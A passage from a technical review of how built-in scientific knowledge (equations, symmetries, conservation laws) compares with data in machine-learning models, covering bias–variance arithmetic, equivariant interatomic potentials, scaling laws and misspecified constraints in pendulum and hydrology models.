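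The n true values form a single point f in n-dimensional space, and the noise ε shifts the measurements away from it. By varying its p parameters, the model can reach only a flat p-dimensional part of that space, and least squares projects the measurements onto this part. If H is the projection, then

prediction = H(f + ε) = Hf + Hε

f − prediction = (f − Hf) − Hε

The term f − Hf is the misspecification, the part of the truth outside the model's reach. It is perpendicular to everything the model can reach, including Hε, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared lengths add. Noise has an average squared length of σ² along each dimension, and Hε has p dimensions, which gives σ²p. Dividing by n gives the average squared error per setting:

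excess error = b² + σ²p/n, where b² = |f − Hf|²/n

It is called an "excess" because it comes on top of the noise in a new measurement, which no model can predict. The two terms are the bias and the variance of the bias–variance trade-off. Every parameter adds σ²/n to the variance, whether or not it is useful. More measurements reduce the variance but don't change b², at least if the engineer keeps repeating the same range of settings.

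The derivation requires at least as many measurements as parameters. It also measures the error only at the settings the engineer used, so it doesn't cover distribution shift.

### Three models compared

In this example, σ² = 1 and three models describe the same system. The mechanistic model has 2 parameters and b² = 0.04. The hybrid has 10 parameters and b² = 0.004. The flexible model has 50 parameters and can match the truth exactly, so b² = 0.

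| Measurements (n) | Mechanistic: 0.04 + 2/n | Hybrid: 0.004 + 10/n | Flexible: 50/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.104 | 0.500 |
| 222 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.225 |
| 1,000 | 0.042 | 0.014 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.0005 |

Two models perform equally well when the number of measurements, n, equals σ² times the difference in their parameter counts, divided by the difference in their b². The mechanistic model and the hybrid are equal at 8/0.036, or about 222 measurements, and the hybrid and the flexible model are equal at 40/0.004, or 10,000. The mechanistic model is therefore best below about 222 measurements, the hybrid between 222 and 10,000, and the flexible model above 10,000.

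The formula also gives the amount of data that prior knowledge can replace. With 1,000 measurements the hybrid's error is 0.014, and the flexible model would need about 3,600 measurements to match it. In general, the flexible model needs 50/(10 + 0.004n) times as many measurements to match a hybrid fitted to n measurements. This ratio is 4.8 at 100 measurements, 3.6 at 1,000 and exactly 1 at 10,000. It can never exceed 5, the ratio of the parameter counts.

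The hybrid's range depends heavily on how wrong its built-in equations are:

| Hybrid's b² | Hybrid is best from | to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | no upper limit |
| 0.001 | 205 | 40,000 |
| 0.004 | 222 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 267 | 4,000 |
| 0.02 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 0.03 | 800 | 1,333 |

Small errors in the hybrid's equations barely change the lower limit but quickly reduce the upper one. Once b² exceeds about 0.033, the hybrid is never the best choice, and the mechanistic model is best until 1,200 measurements, when the flexible model overtakes it. The hybrid would still be slightly less biased than the mechanistic model, but not by enough to offset the error added by estimating its eight extra parameters. Stronger assumptions are more useful when the data are noisier. If σ² is 4 instead of 1, both limits in the original example quadruple, to 889 and 40,000.

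An engineer doesn't know b² in advance, and most bioreactor models are not linear in their parameters, so these numbers illustrate the trade-off only qualitatively. Whether learning curves cross this way in practice has to be tested with data.

### Symmetry as extra data

A function is invariant if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged. For example, rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. Invariance is the simplest case of equivariance, and if the symmetry is exact, building it into a model removes parameters without adding bias.

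Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated what this is worth in linear regression. Their inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, and the true function is linear and exactly invariant. They compare an ordinary least-squares fit with the same fit averaged over all the transformations, which makes it invariant. If n is greater than d + 1, averaging reduces the expected squared error by

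σ²·q/(n − d − 1)

where q is the number of dimensions that the symmetry rules out. For example, if a prediction uses 50 interchangeable sensors, only the sum of their readings can matter, so the symmetry rules out 49 of the 50 dimensions. With 100 measurements and σ² = 1, it removes an error of 49/49 = 1 from a total of about 1.02. A mirror symmetry that flips the sign of one input only forces that input's coefficient to be zero, and it saves about 0.02. The cost of a parameter is now σ²/(n − d − 1) instead of σ²/n because the inputs are random and the test uses new ones.

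Many earlier results had shown only that symmetry improves worst-case guarantees, which left open the possibility that ordinary training would find the symmetry unaided. Elesedy and Zaidi rule this out for their setting by splitting any predictor into a symmetric part and a remainder that averages to zero over the transformations. When the true function is symmetric, the remainder only adds error, and training on noisy data almost always produces one. When the symmetry is only approximate, the invariant model has a squared bias, b², equal to the squared size of the part of the true function that breaks the symmetry.

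Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extend the analysis to curved functions. They study kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth function by penalising roughness, and find that

excess error ∝ (σ²V/n)^(s/(s + d/2))

Here d is the dimension of the input space, s measures how smooth the true function is, and V is the volume of the input space after merging all equivalent inputs. The inputs must lie in a bounded space, and the symmetry must be exact. Up to a constant factor, no other method can do better in the worst case.

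A finite set of transformations divides V by the number of transformations in the set, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of measurements by that number. Five interchangeable objects have 5! = 120 orderings, so each measurement counts as 120. For images of m by m pixels whose content can shift in any direction, the factor is m².

Continuous symmetries also reduce d, so the error falls faster as data is added. Five points in space have 15 coordinates, but shifting and rotating them all together accounts for six of these, leaving nine. If s = 10, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 56 times as much data without these symmetries and about 28 times with them.

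Small data sets do not get the full factor of 120, although modellers need it most when they have few data. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, show that the gain approaches the number of transformations only as the number of measurements grows.

### What a correct equation is worth

A known differential equation can also speed up learning. Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, analyse a loss much like that of a PINN: the misfit to the data, plus λ times the roughness of the function, plus μ times its violation of the equation. They minimise it over all sufficiently smooth functions instead of over a network's weights. For linear equations they prove that this amounts to a kernel method, meaning a linear regression on transformed inputs. Leaving out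 constants, logarithmic factors and a term of order 1/n, the squared error is then at most

λ·(roughness of the truth) + μ·(violation of the equation by the truth) + σ²N/n

This has the same form as b² + σ²p/n. The first two terms are the bias, and N, the effective dimension, replaces the parameter count. A larger μ rules out more functions, which reduces N, but it increases the bias if the real system doesn't exactly satisfy the equation.

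Their worked example uses a simple equation, df/dx = 0, which holds only if f is constant. If the equation is exactly true, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n. If it is false, the error falls in proportion to n^(−2/3), the same rate as for a learner that knows only that f is smooth. Reducing the error to a hundredth then takes 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. A slightly wrong equation still helps, because the n^(−2/3) term is multiplied by the size of the violation, but the error eventually falls at the slower rate.

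In a check on simulated data with up to 10,000 measurements, the error fell as n^(−1.02) when the truth was constant and as n^(−0.77) when it had a slight V shape. To get the benefit, a modeller has to set μ according to how wrong the equation is. This is unknown, but testing several values of μ on held-out data can give an estimate.

The guarantee for actual PINNs is weaker. Doumèche's *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) gives a rate of n^(−1/2) for PINNs with additional regularisation and linear equations, and notes that many algorithms attain it, including kernel methods that use only smoothness. The result is an upper bound on the error, so PINNs may do better, but it is not evidence that the equation helps them.

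Measurements are scarcer than points at which to check an equation, so it matters how far such checks can replace measurements. *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods* (Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, 2026) counts the two separately, with n measurements of a function and m measurements of its derivatives. One motivating case is the energy of a group of atoms, where the forces are the slopes of the energy. Forces determine the energy except for a constant, which no amount of force data can supply. With enough force data, only that constant remains to be learned from the energies, so the squared error falls as 1/n. This requires m to grow at least as fast as n². Ignoring constant factors, 100 energies would need at least 10,000 force measurements. Beyond that, more force measurements don't improve the rate.

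When an equation constrains only some of the variables, the data must determine how the function depends on the others. Suppose a function has four variables and smoothness s = 5, and an equation constrains its curvature in three of them. With enough data on the equation, the error falls with additional measurements at the same rate as for a function of one variable. Reducing the squared error to a tenth then takes about 13 times as many measurements, compared with about 25 times without the equation.

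Adding derivative data can also make predictions less accurate. Brogat-Motte and colleagues cite work by Fisher and coauthors that found this under some conditions in a related type of model.

The theorems for differential equations cover only linear ones, in which the unknown function and its derivatives never multiply each other. The equation for cells growing at a known constant rate is linear, but the full bioreactor equations are nonlinear because the growth term multiplies the cell concentration by a function of the sugar concentration. Brogat-Motte and colleagues list nonlinear equations and misspecified constraints as open problems, and most hybrid models have at least one of the two.

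### Dividing one unknown function into several

Engineers often know which factors act together even when they have no equations for them. This knowledge can save more data than any of the equations above, because the number of experiments needed to learn an arbitrary function grows exponentially with its number of inputs (the curse of dimensionality).

Suppose an outcome depends on nine yes-or-no factors. An unrestricted rule is a table with 2⁹ = 512 entries. Now suppose three modules each combine a separate group of three factors into one yes-or-no result, and a fourth module combines those results. Each module is a table with 2³ = 8 entries, so the whole model has 32. Adding a fourth group of three factors would increase the unrestricted table to 4,096 entries, but the modular model to only 48. The amount of data the model needs depends mainly on the number of inputs to its largest module.

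Andreas Schuppert developed this idea for continuous systems in 2000, and again with Bernold Fiedler in 2008. *A training strategy for hybrid models to break the curse of dimensionality* (Samadi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) summarises the main theorem. The modules must form a tree, with each result feeding into only one later module. If no unknown module has more than d inputs, data spread densely around a suitable d-dimensional surface are enough to determine all the unknown modules, even if the whole system has many more inputs. The model can then predict far from that surface. These conditions are easier to meet in a chemical plant, where operators vary a few settings together, than in a hospital, where patients differ in many ways at once.

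Samadi and colleagues therefore worked out a version for scattered yes-or-no data. If two cases differ only in the inputs to one module and have different outcomes, the module must give different results for those two sets of inputs. Each module has only two possible results, so if input sets A and B give different results, and so do B and C, then A and C must give the same result. Once a chain of such comparisons links all the possible input sets for a module, its result for each set is known, except for which result to call "yes". The method then predicts untested cases by ruling out any outcome that would contradict the chains.

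They tested it on simulated systems with 8 to 12 inputs and three first-layer modules. When trained on 20% of all possible cases, the structured model had an average accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for a deep neural network. At 40%, the averages were 0.99 and 0.91. The structured model was built with the exact structure of the simulated systems and the neural network was not, so the comparison measures the value of perfect prior knowledge.

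More recent experiments by Samadi and Schuppert show a limit to how far known structure can reduce the need for data. They used four modules with four inputs each, so the final module had 16 possible input combinations, and they left between one and six of these out of the training data. Accuracy was 0.99 to 1.00 on the remaining combinations and 0.35 to 0.56 on the missing ones, about what guessing would achieve. A structured model can predict a case that is missing from the training data, but only if those data include every combination of inputs that the case gives to each module.

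### Why counting parameters misjudges large networks

Large neural networks often predict well with far fewer measurements than they would need if every weight added σ²/n to the expected prediction error. By that rule, a network with a million weights would need millions of measurements. When a model has more parameters than measurements, its predictions depend on the training procedure, because many parameter settings fit the data perfectly and the procedure determines which one is used.

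Elesedy and Zaidi's calculation covers this case for linear regression. Their procedure picks the perfect fit with the smallest weights, as gradient descent tends to do in such models. With 100 measurements and σ² = 1, their formulas imply that noise causes an error of about 1 with 50 parameters and 10 with 90. The error becomes infinite around 100 parameters, then falls to 11 with 110, about 1 with 200 and 0.11 with 1,000. This second fall is called double descent. It happens because 1,000 parameters allow many settings that pass through every noisy reading, some of them with small weights, whereas 100 parameters allow only one, which usually has enormous weights.

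However, the 1,000-parameter fit in the same example recovers on average only a tenth of the true signal, because it spreads small weights over every input. It would do well only if the true relationship happened to resemble the solutions that the fitting procedure tends to produce.

Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that such preferences, which he calls soft inductive biases, explain much of the success of large networks, and that double descent is less mysterious than its reputation suggests. A hard bias excludes some functions entirely, for example by allowing only cubic curves. A soft bias might allow a curve of degree 50 but penalise higher powers more heavily, so the fit uses them only if the data strongly support them. The penalty in a PINN and pretraining on simulated data are both soft biases.

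The formula b² + σ²p/n is still a guide if we replace the parameter count p with an effective dimension, such as the N of Doumèche and colleagues. N is the sum of a/(1 + a) over all the independent directions in which the function can vary, where a is large for directions the penalties barely restrict. Suppose a model has 1,000 directions, of which 20 have a = 9 and the other 980 have a = 0.01. The first group contributes 18 and the second about 10, so the effective dimension is about 28. The effective dimension of a deep network is much harder to work out, and it depends on the training procedure and the data as well as the architecture.

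If a soft bias reduced the flexible model's effective dimension from 50 to 15 without adding systematic error, the model would overtake the hybrid at 1,250 measurements instead of 10,000. The hybrid would still be the best of the three models between 222 and 1,250 measurements. A similar effect may explain why Hur and colleagues' plain network nearly matched their best full-coverage hybrid after pretraining on simulated growth curves. Soft biases also help the learned part of a hybrid, so a growth-rate network with 1,000 weights doesn't necessarily need much more data than one with ten.

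Models with equally low average error can still make different predictions. Miller, in *Underspecification, inductive bias, and hybrid modeling*, notes that very flexible models can explain the same data equally well with parameter settings that have different properties. For example, two networks with the same effective dimension and the same test error may disagree completely about a bioreactor run with ten times the usual sugar. Built-in mass balances would at least rule out predictions in which cell mass appears without a source.

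## Does the advantage of prior knowledge last as data grow?

Prior knowledge usually helps when data are scarce. Whether it still helps when data are plentiful depends on the kind of knowledge and on whether the modeller is short of data, parameters or computation. In theory, an exactly true assumption never stops helping, while a slightly wrong one eventually limits the model's accuracy. Learning curves, which plot prediction error against the amount of training data, can test this. The most informative ones come from molecular simulation, where data sets have grown from hundreds of examples to tens of millions.

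### When every run is expensive

Bioreactor data are scarce, partly because each run is slow. Runs are also expensive, and drawing and analysing samples takes skilled labour (Peng, Khuat and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications*). Sensors record many more variables than there are samples, and flexible models easily overfit such data.

*Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) describes a comparison based on 81 fed-batch runs in which hamster cells produced antibodies. The researchers trained models only on runs that yielded less than 580 milligrams of product per litre, then tested them on runs that yielded more. The error of a hybrid of mass balances and a neural network rose by 5–10%, while the error of partial least squares, a standard statistical method, rose by 50–80%. The comparison tested distribution shift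 as well as data scarcity. Partial least squares is also a linear method, so we can't infer from this result how a more flexible data-driven model would have done.

A learning curve requires the same comparison at several sample sizes, and few companies can afford to run a bioreactor 100 times. Researchers can use simulators instead. *Embedding Linear Equality Constraints in Probabilistic Neural Networks for Dynamic Modelling* (2026) trains models of chemical reactors on 1, 6, 30 and 60 simulated runs with 5% noise. *Machine learning-based hybrid dynamic modeling and economic predictive control of carbon capture* (2025) compares a hybrid with two neural networks on a simulated system that removes carbon dioxide from a ship's exhaust. All three models improved with more data, but the hybrid had the lowest errors. With small training sets, only the hybrid could predict a gas temperature accurately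 over many steps. Simulated tests favour the hybrid if its equations match the simulator's.

Hybrids need at least as much data as mechanistic models, because their learned part has to be trained. *Hybrid Modeling of the Reversed‐Phase Chromatographic Purification of an Oligonucleotide* makes this point about purifying short strands of genetic material. It trains its hybrid on three runs and tests it on three more. *On the Prediction of pDNA Productivity Across Diverse Bioprocesses Using Ensemble Hybrid* uses 11 experiments for training and three for testing. With only three test runs, a single unusual one can change which model looks best. *Bridging mechanism and data* (Eriksson, Häggström and colleagues, 2026), a review of hybrids in cancer and ageing research, concludes that such methods "alleviate rather than eliminate data limitations".

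### A steeper curve for molecules

An interatomic potential is a function that gives the energy of a group of atoms, and therefore the forces on them, from their positions. Chemists use the forces to simulate molecules and materials. Quantum mechanical calculations can supply accurate energies and forces, but they are slow, so researchers run them for a sample of arrangements and train a neural network to predict the energies and forces of others. They can get more training data by buying more computing time, which a bioreactor engineer cannot do.

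Over a wide range of sizes, the error E of such a network tends to fall as a power of the number n of training examples:

E = B·n^(−β)

On logarithmic axes this power law is a straight line with slope −β. Prior knowledge can help by reducing B, which lowers the error by the same factor at every dataset size. It can also help by increasing β, and then the advantage grows as data are added. Most comparisons of learning methods have found differences only in B.

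NequIP, an equivariant potential published in 2022, seemed to be an exception. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the shift to machine learning in quantum chemistry, NequIP predicted forces in water and ice at least as well from 133 training examples as an earlier model did from 133,500. That is a best case from a single system, and the two models differed in more than their symmetry. A better-controlled experiment compared a version of the network that used only quantities unaffected by rotation, such as distances, with versions that also used directions, which turn with the molecule. The versions with directions had a larger β, although all the versions had similar numbers of weights.

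Built-in knowledge sometimes helps more as data grow, contrary to the common view that it matters most when data are scarce. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) cites recent work comparing built-in equivariance with its usual alternative, data augmentation, which trains an ordinary network on transformed copies of the data. Augmentation gave better accuracy on small data sets, but one kind of built-in equivariance improved faster as data were added. The pattern isn't universal. In *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026), augmentation improved all the ordinary networks, but the equivariant ones still did better.

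### Data, parameters and computation

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, measured separate slopes for data, parameters and computation. They trained four kinds of potential on up to 34 million molecules, showing each molecule to the network once, and fitted the formula

E = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data. If parameters are plentiful, halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. The same calculation works for parameters, and for computation if the modeller divides it in the best way between a larger model and more data. Their exponents imply these multiples:

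| Model | Built-in geometry | Data | Parameters | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | no rotational symmetry | 9.4 | 11.9 | 132 |
| EGNN | vectors | 5.9 | 5.9 | 55 |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles | 4.0 | 3.8 | 15 |
| eSEN | vectors and more complex shapes | 2.5 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

The plain network needs 132 times as much computation to halve its error, and eSEN needs less than six times, so their results move further apart as the budget grows. This was also true when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time in hours, which matters because equivariant networks often use graphics processors less efficiently.

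Symmetry may not explain all of these differences. GemNet-OC carries simpler geometric quantities than EGNN but has better slopes, perhaps because each of its messages combines information about four atoms. Comparing versions of eSEN is cleaner, and allowing the model to carry more complex shapes improved its slope for computation. The plain network was also a weak point of comparison. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could not train standard transformers (the architecture behind language models) stably on this task, so they used a simpler network that got worse when they added layers. All the models had to fit on one graphics processor, so the slopes may not hold for much larger models.

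Neither augmentation nor a penalty closed the gap. In one test, the plain network was trained for 100 passes over 1% of the data. Augmentation stopped it from overfitting, but its slope for computation stayed at about 0.14, and eSEN's lead continued to grow. In another, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a soft constraint, a penalty for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule. The error then fell slightly faster with data, more slowly with parameters and at the same rate with computation. Each training step also took six times as much computation, so the penalty was not worth using where more data were available.

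Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, found a smaller benefit in a different task. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide, then trained a standard transformer and an equivariant version with a similar design to predict where the objects would be a moment later.

With unlimited data, the equivariant transformer had about half the error of the standard one at every amount of computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. According to the fitted curves, the standard transformer would need about 12 times as many operations to match an equivariant one trained with 10¹⁸. Error fell as a power of computation, with an exponent of 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If extrapolated, the curves would cross at around 10²⁷ operations,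 but that is a hundred million times more than the largest experiment used.

Brehmer and colleagues fixed the computation at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of different examples by a factor of 100,000. Without augmentation, the standard transformer fell far behind the equivariant network on small data sets, but it matched that network when trained with augmentation and thousands of passes through the same examples. The equivariant network still made better use of a given amount of computation when data were unlimited.

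The results for parameters are opposite to those of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. The equivariant network's error fell more slowly as parameters were added (α = 0.35, compared with 0.91) but faster with longer training (β = 0.73, compared with 0.38). Brehmer and colleagues suggest that a small equivariant network does well at first because equivariant operations describe free fall very compactly, but that collisions require many more parameters.

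Both networks also had other knowledge built in. Neither depended on the order in which an object's parts were listed, and both moved each object as a rigid whole, which greatly improved early versions. The experiment therefore measures the value of adding rotations, reflections and shifts to a model that already has several correct assumptions. The comparison also counts theoretical operations, and actual training times for the same count could differ by a factor of ten. If the equivariant network were the slower one, that difference would cancel most of the twelvefold saving.

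### Which symmetries can a network learn?

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, was equivariant by design, but AlphaFold 3 uses an ordinary architecture with data augmentation. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes this as the most notable example of a wider trend away from built-in symmetry. The main reason is that, with large data sets, augmentation can perform about as well with simpler code and less computation. AlphaFold 3 also handles molecules other than proteins and differs from AlphaFold 2 in many other ways, so its success doesn't show how much equivariance contributes.

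A direct comparison gave the opposite result. Zatom-1, a model of molecules and materials, also has no built-in rotational symmetry. Its developers built an equivariant counterpart, and *Zatom-1* (2026) reports that this counterpart learned faster and scored higher on molecular tasks.

Some symmetries are much easier to learn than others. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate how many transformed copies of one structure a network would need to learn each symmetry. They assume that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström, roughly a tenth of the length of a short chemical bond.

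| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion (flipping the structure through a point) | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shifts of a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

Large data sets contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so they can feasibly cover 20,000 orientations, but no data set could cover every reordering of the atoms. Almost all modern potentials therefore build in the symmetries for shifts and reordering, even when their developers call them "unconstrained".

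PET, a transformer-based potential developed by Bigi and colleagues, has to learn rotational symmetry from data. A version with 730 million parameters scored 0.924 on a benchmark for identifying stable materials, almost the same as eSEN's 0.925. A smaller PET trained on molecules had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven groups of test molecules, and lower force errors on five. It needed three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less computation, and the total was probably similar. For the materials benchmark, Bigi and colleagues also averaged PET's predictions over many rotations, which restores much of the symmetry after training, but this made a significant difference to only one of the scores.

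PET's success shows that a well-designed network can match an equivariant one without built-in rotational symmetry. This doesn't contradict the slopes that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured, because the plain network in their study had a different architecture. We can't tell from final scores which model would improve more with ten times the data.

Small violations of symmetry occasionally have large effects. Titanium atoms can sit in a highly symmetric arrangement that is unstable even though all the forces balance. A search for a stable structure that starts from this arrangement never leaves it if the potential is exactly equivariant. PET's slight asymmetry pushes the atoms towards a more stable arrangement, which is useful for finding stable structures but misleading for studying the original one.

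### Forces that do not conserve energy

Energy conservation is harder to learn than rotational symmetry. Most potentials predict a single energy and calculate the forces from its slope, so the forces do no net work when the atoms move around and return to where they started. Some newer networks predict the forces directly, which is two to three times as fast, but these forces aren't guaranteed to conserve energy. Networks can't learn this property through augmentation, because it concerns how the forces at neighbouring arrangements of atoms are related.

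Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, trained both designs on the same data for liquid water. The direct version was faster, but its force errors were about 30% higher. They then simulated isolated water, whose total energy should stay constant. The direct version heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). ORB, a general-purpose model that had not been trained on this data set, heated it about ten times faster.

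Test error does not capture this because it averages over separate snapshots. A simulation applies the predicted forces thousands of times in a row, so even a small error adds up if it consistently pushes the atoms in the direction they are already moving.

Chemists can remove the extra heat with a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the speeds of the simulated atoms. Strong adjustments to individual atoms kept the temperature right but slowed the mixing of the water about fivefold, which cancelled out the gain in speed. Adjusting all the atoms together disturbed their motion less but left the oxygen atoms about 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms about 4 degrees too cold.

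Larger data sets should reduce the problem, because more accurate models should conserve energy better, but more data had not removed it by 2026. That year, Bigi and colleagues reported that direct-force models often performed worse in practical use than conservative models with the same or higher test error. They recommend using direct forces mainly to speed up early training. The 2024 experiments had shown that a network could first learn direct forces and then be fine-tuned to calculate forces from an energy, which gave the accuracy of a conservative model in much less training time. A simulation can also use direct forces at most steps and correct them with conservative forces at every eighth step, which takes only about 20% longer than using direct forces throughout.

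### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge into a system. This helps at first, but general methods that can use more computation eventually overtake it. One of his examples is chess, where programs based on massive search beat programs based on human understanding of the game. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite the essay as support for a common belief that large networks should discover symmetries for themselves. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti see signs that chemistry's "bitter-lesson moment is coming", at least for some geometric symmetries.

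The evidence from molecules supports Sutton only in part. PET does well without built-in rotational symmetry, but potentials still need built-in symmetry under reordering of atoms, and dropping energy conservation damages simulations. Sutton's argument is strongest against knowledge that is slightly wrong, and an exact symmetry has no such error. If the slopes that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured hold for larger models, equivariance helps models gain more from additional computation.

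The argument also assumes that more data are available, but in many sciences they are not. Hydrologists can't collect another century of flood records in a year. For biology, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *From Mechanistic Models to AI Synergy* that large labelled data sets are difficult or even impossible to obtain directly from experiments. They add that training on unlabelled data first, or on simulated data, can reduce the need for labelled data.

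Researchers generated the training data for the molecular studies by solving approximate equations of quantum mechanics, and Brehmer and colleagues generated theirs with a physics simulator. A network can more easily do without built-in laws when a mechanistic model that obeys those laws can supply millions of examples. For most bioreactors, nobody has a simulator of living cells accurate enough to do this.

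### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Even with abundant data, a network can predict accurately without learning the law behind the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this on planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, the model's R² was above 0.9999.

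Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, the force is proportional to m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should learn this from a few examples, but its predictions for our solar system were poor after training on 1% of the true forces. They next fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems, used symbolic regression to find formulas that matched its predictions, and got a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include distance. They got Newton's formula every time from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

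One weakness of the test is that a planet's mass is almost impossible to infer from its orbit, because light and heavy planets follow nearly the same path around a much heavier sun. The network may therefore have lacked information it needed to predict the force. But that doesn't easily explain why the formula leaves out distance, since the network received the positions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from data which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers numerical coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks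 to recover from their own small errors.

These changes improved the predictions, but what the networks learned still depended on how many past positions they received. When a network received 100, Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from its internal values almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). This resembles Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, which came before Newton's explanation. When they limited the network to two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. The restriction built in the fact from mechanics that a planet's position and velocity are enough to determine its next position.

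The network that was given 100 positions made the better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. A correct inductive bias brought the network closer to the physical law but made its forecasts less accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. All their simulated planets orbited the same sun, so two positions contained enough information to calculate the next one. With suns of different masses, a network would need data from more of the orbit to work out how strongly the sun pulls.

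A hybrid can build in more of the physics and leave less to be learned. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and coauthors (2023), who built Newton's laws of motion into a neural network and left it to learn the force between the bodies. Lemos and coauthors recovered the law of gravity from data on orbits.

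## When does built-in knowledge make predictions worse?

Newton's laws describe the planets almost perfectly, so building them into a model of the solar system carries little risk. Most scientific knowledge is less reliable, and building it into a model can make predictions worse for three reasons. The equation may be wrong or too simple for the system. It may be right, but the measurements may not satisfy it. Or it may be right but make the network hard to train. A remedy for the first problem can fail to help with the third.

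### Equations that do not fit the system

More data cannot correct a hard constraint that is wrong. Suppose friction halves a pendulum's energy every minute, but the model requires the energy to stay constant. Over the first minute, the true energy falls from 1 to 0.5. The best constant estimate is about 0.72, which leaves a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 0.14. Even ten million measurements would not reduce the error below that, because they would only help estimate the best constant more precisely.

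A Hamiltonian neural network, which keeps its learned energy H constant, can't accurately model a pendulum with friction, whatever quantity it learns as H. This is because a group of starting states evolving under Hamilton's equations always covers the same area in a plot of position against momentum, whereas friction shrinks the group towards the point where the pendulum hangs still.

Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021) simulated 120 pendulum data sets in *MC-LSTM*, most of them with friction. Their network also tracks energy, but it allows some to leave the system. Its mean squared error was 0.01, compared with 0.07 for an ordinary LSTM. Without friction, it did about as well as a Hamiltonian network. Tracking energy was therefore useful, and the mistake was to assume that none could escape.

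The same equation can improve predictions in some places and worsen them in others. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling* (Farmani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) added an equation for the downward drainage of water to a neural network that conserves mass. The change greatly improved predictions in arid and snow-dominated basins but worsened them in rain-dominated ones.

Training may give no sign that an equation is wrong. *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes PINNs trained with wrong coefficients for two fluid problems, one of them the flow in a box with a sliding lid. Their training losses were as low as or lower than those of correctly specified networks, although their solutions differed substantially. In one test, networks trained with a Reynolds number (the ratio of inertia to viscosity) of 150 instead of the stated 100 fitted the equation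 best at 150, so they had solved the equation they were given. Checking whether that equation fits the real system requires measurements of the system.

When built-in equations are inaccurate, a learned correction can recover some of the lost accuracy. Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026) report in *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* that such a correction substantially reduced the resulting errors in four kinds of problem. However, the correction can also make the mechanism harder to interpret.

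### Data that break a true law

Water is conserved in every river basin, but the measured inflows and outflows may not balance. Suppose 1,000 millimetres of rain falls in a year, of which 600 evaporate and 400 reach the river. If the rainfall data are 10% too high, a model that conserves water and gets evaporation right predicts 1,100 − 600 = 500 millimetres of flow, 25% too much. Unmeasured water can also enter through springs or leave through aquifers and canals.

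LSTMs predict river flow better than conceptual models do. In 2020 the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that this might be because an LSTM doesn't have to conserve water, so it can learn to compensate for consistent errors in the data.

Testing this idea requires a network that conserves water but otherwise resembles an LSTM. Hoedt and colleagues had built one, the mass-conserving LSTM or MC-LSTM. Its memory cells hold amounts of water, c, which it updates every day:

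m = R·c(yesterday) + i·rain

h = o × m

c(today) = (1 − o) × m

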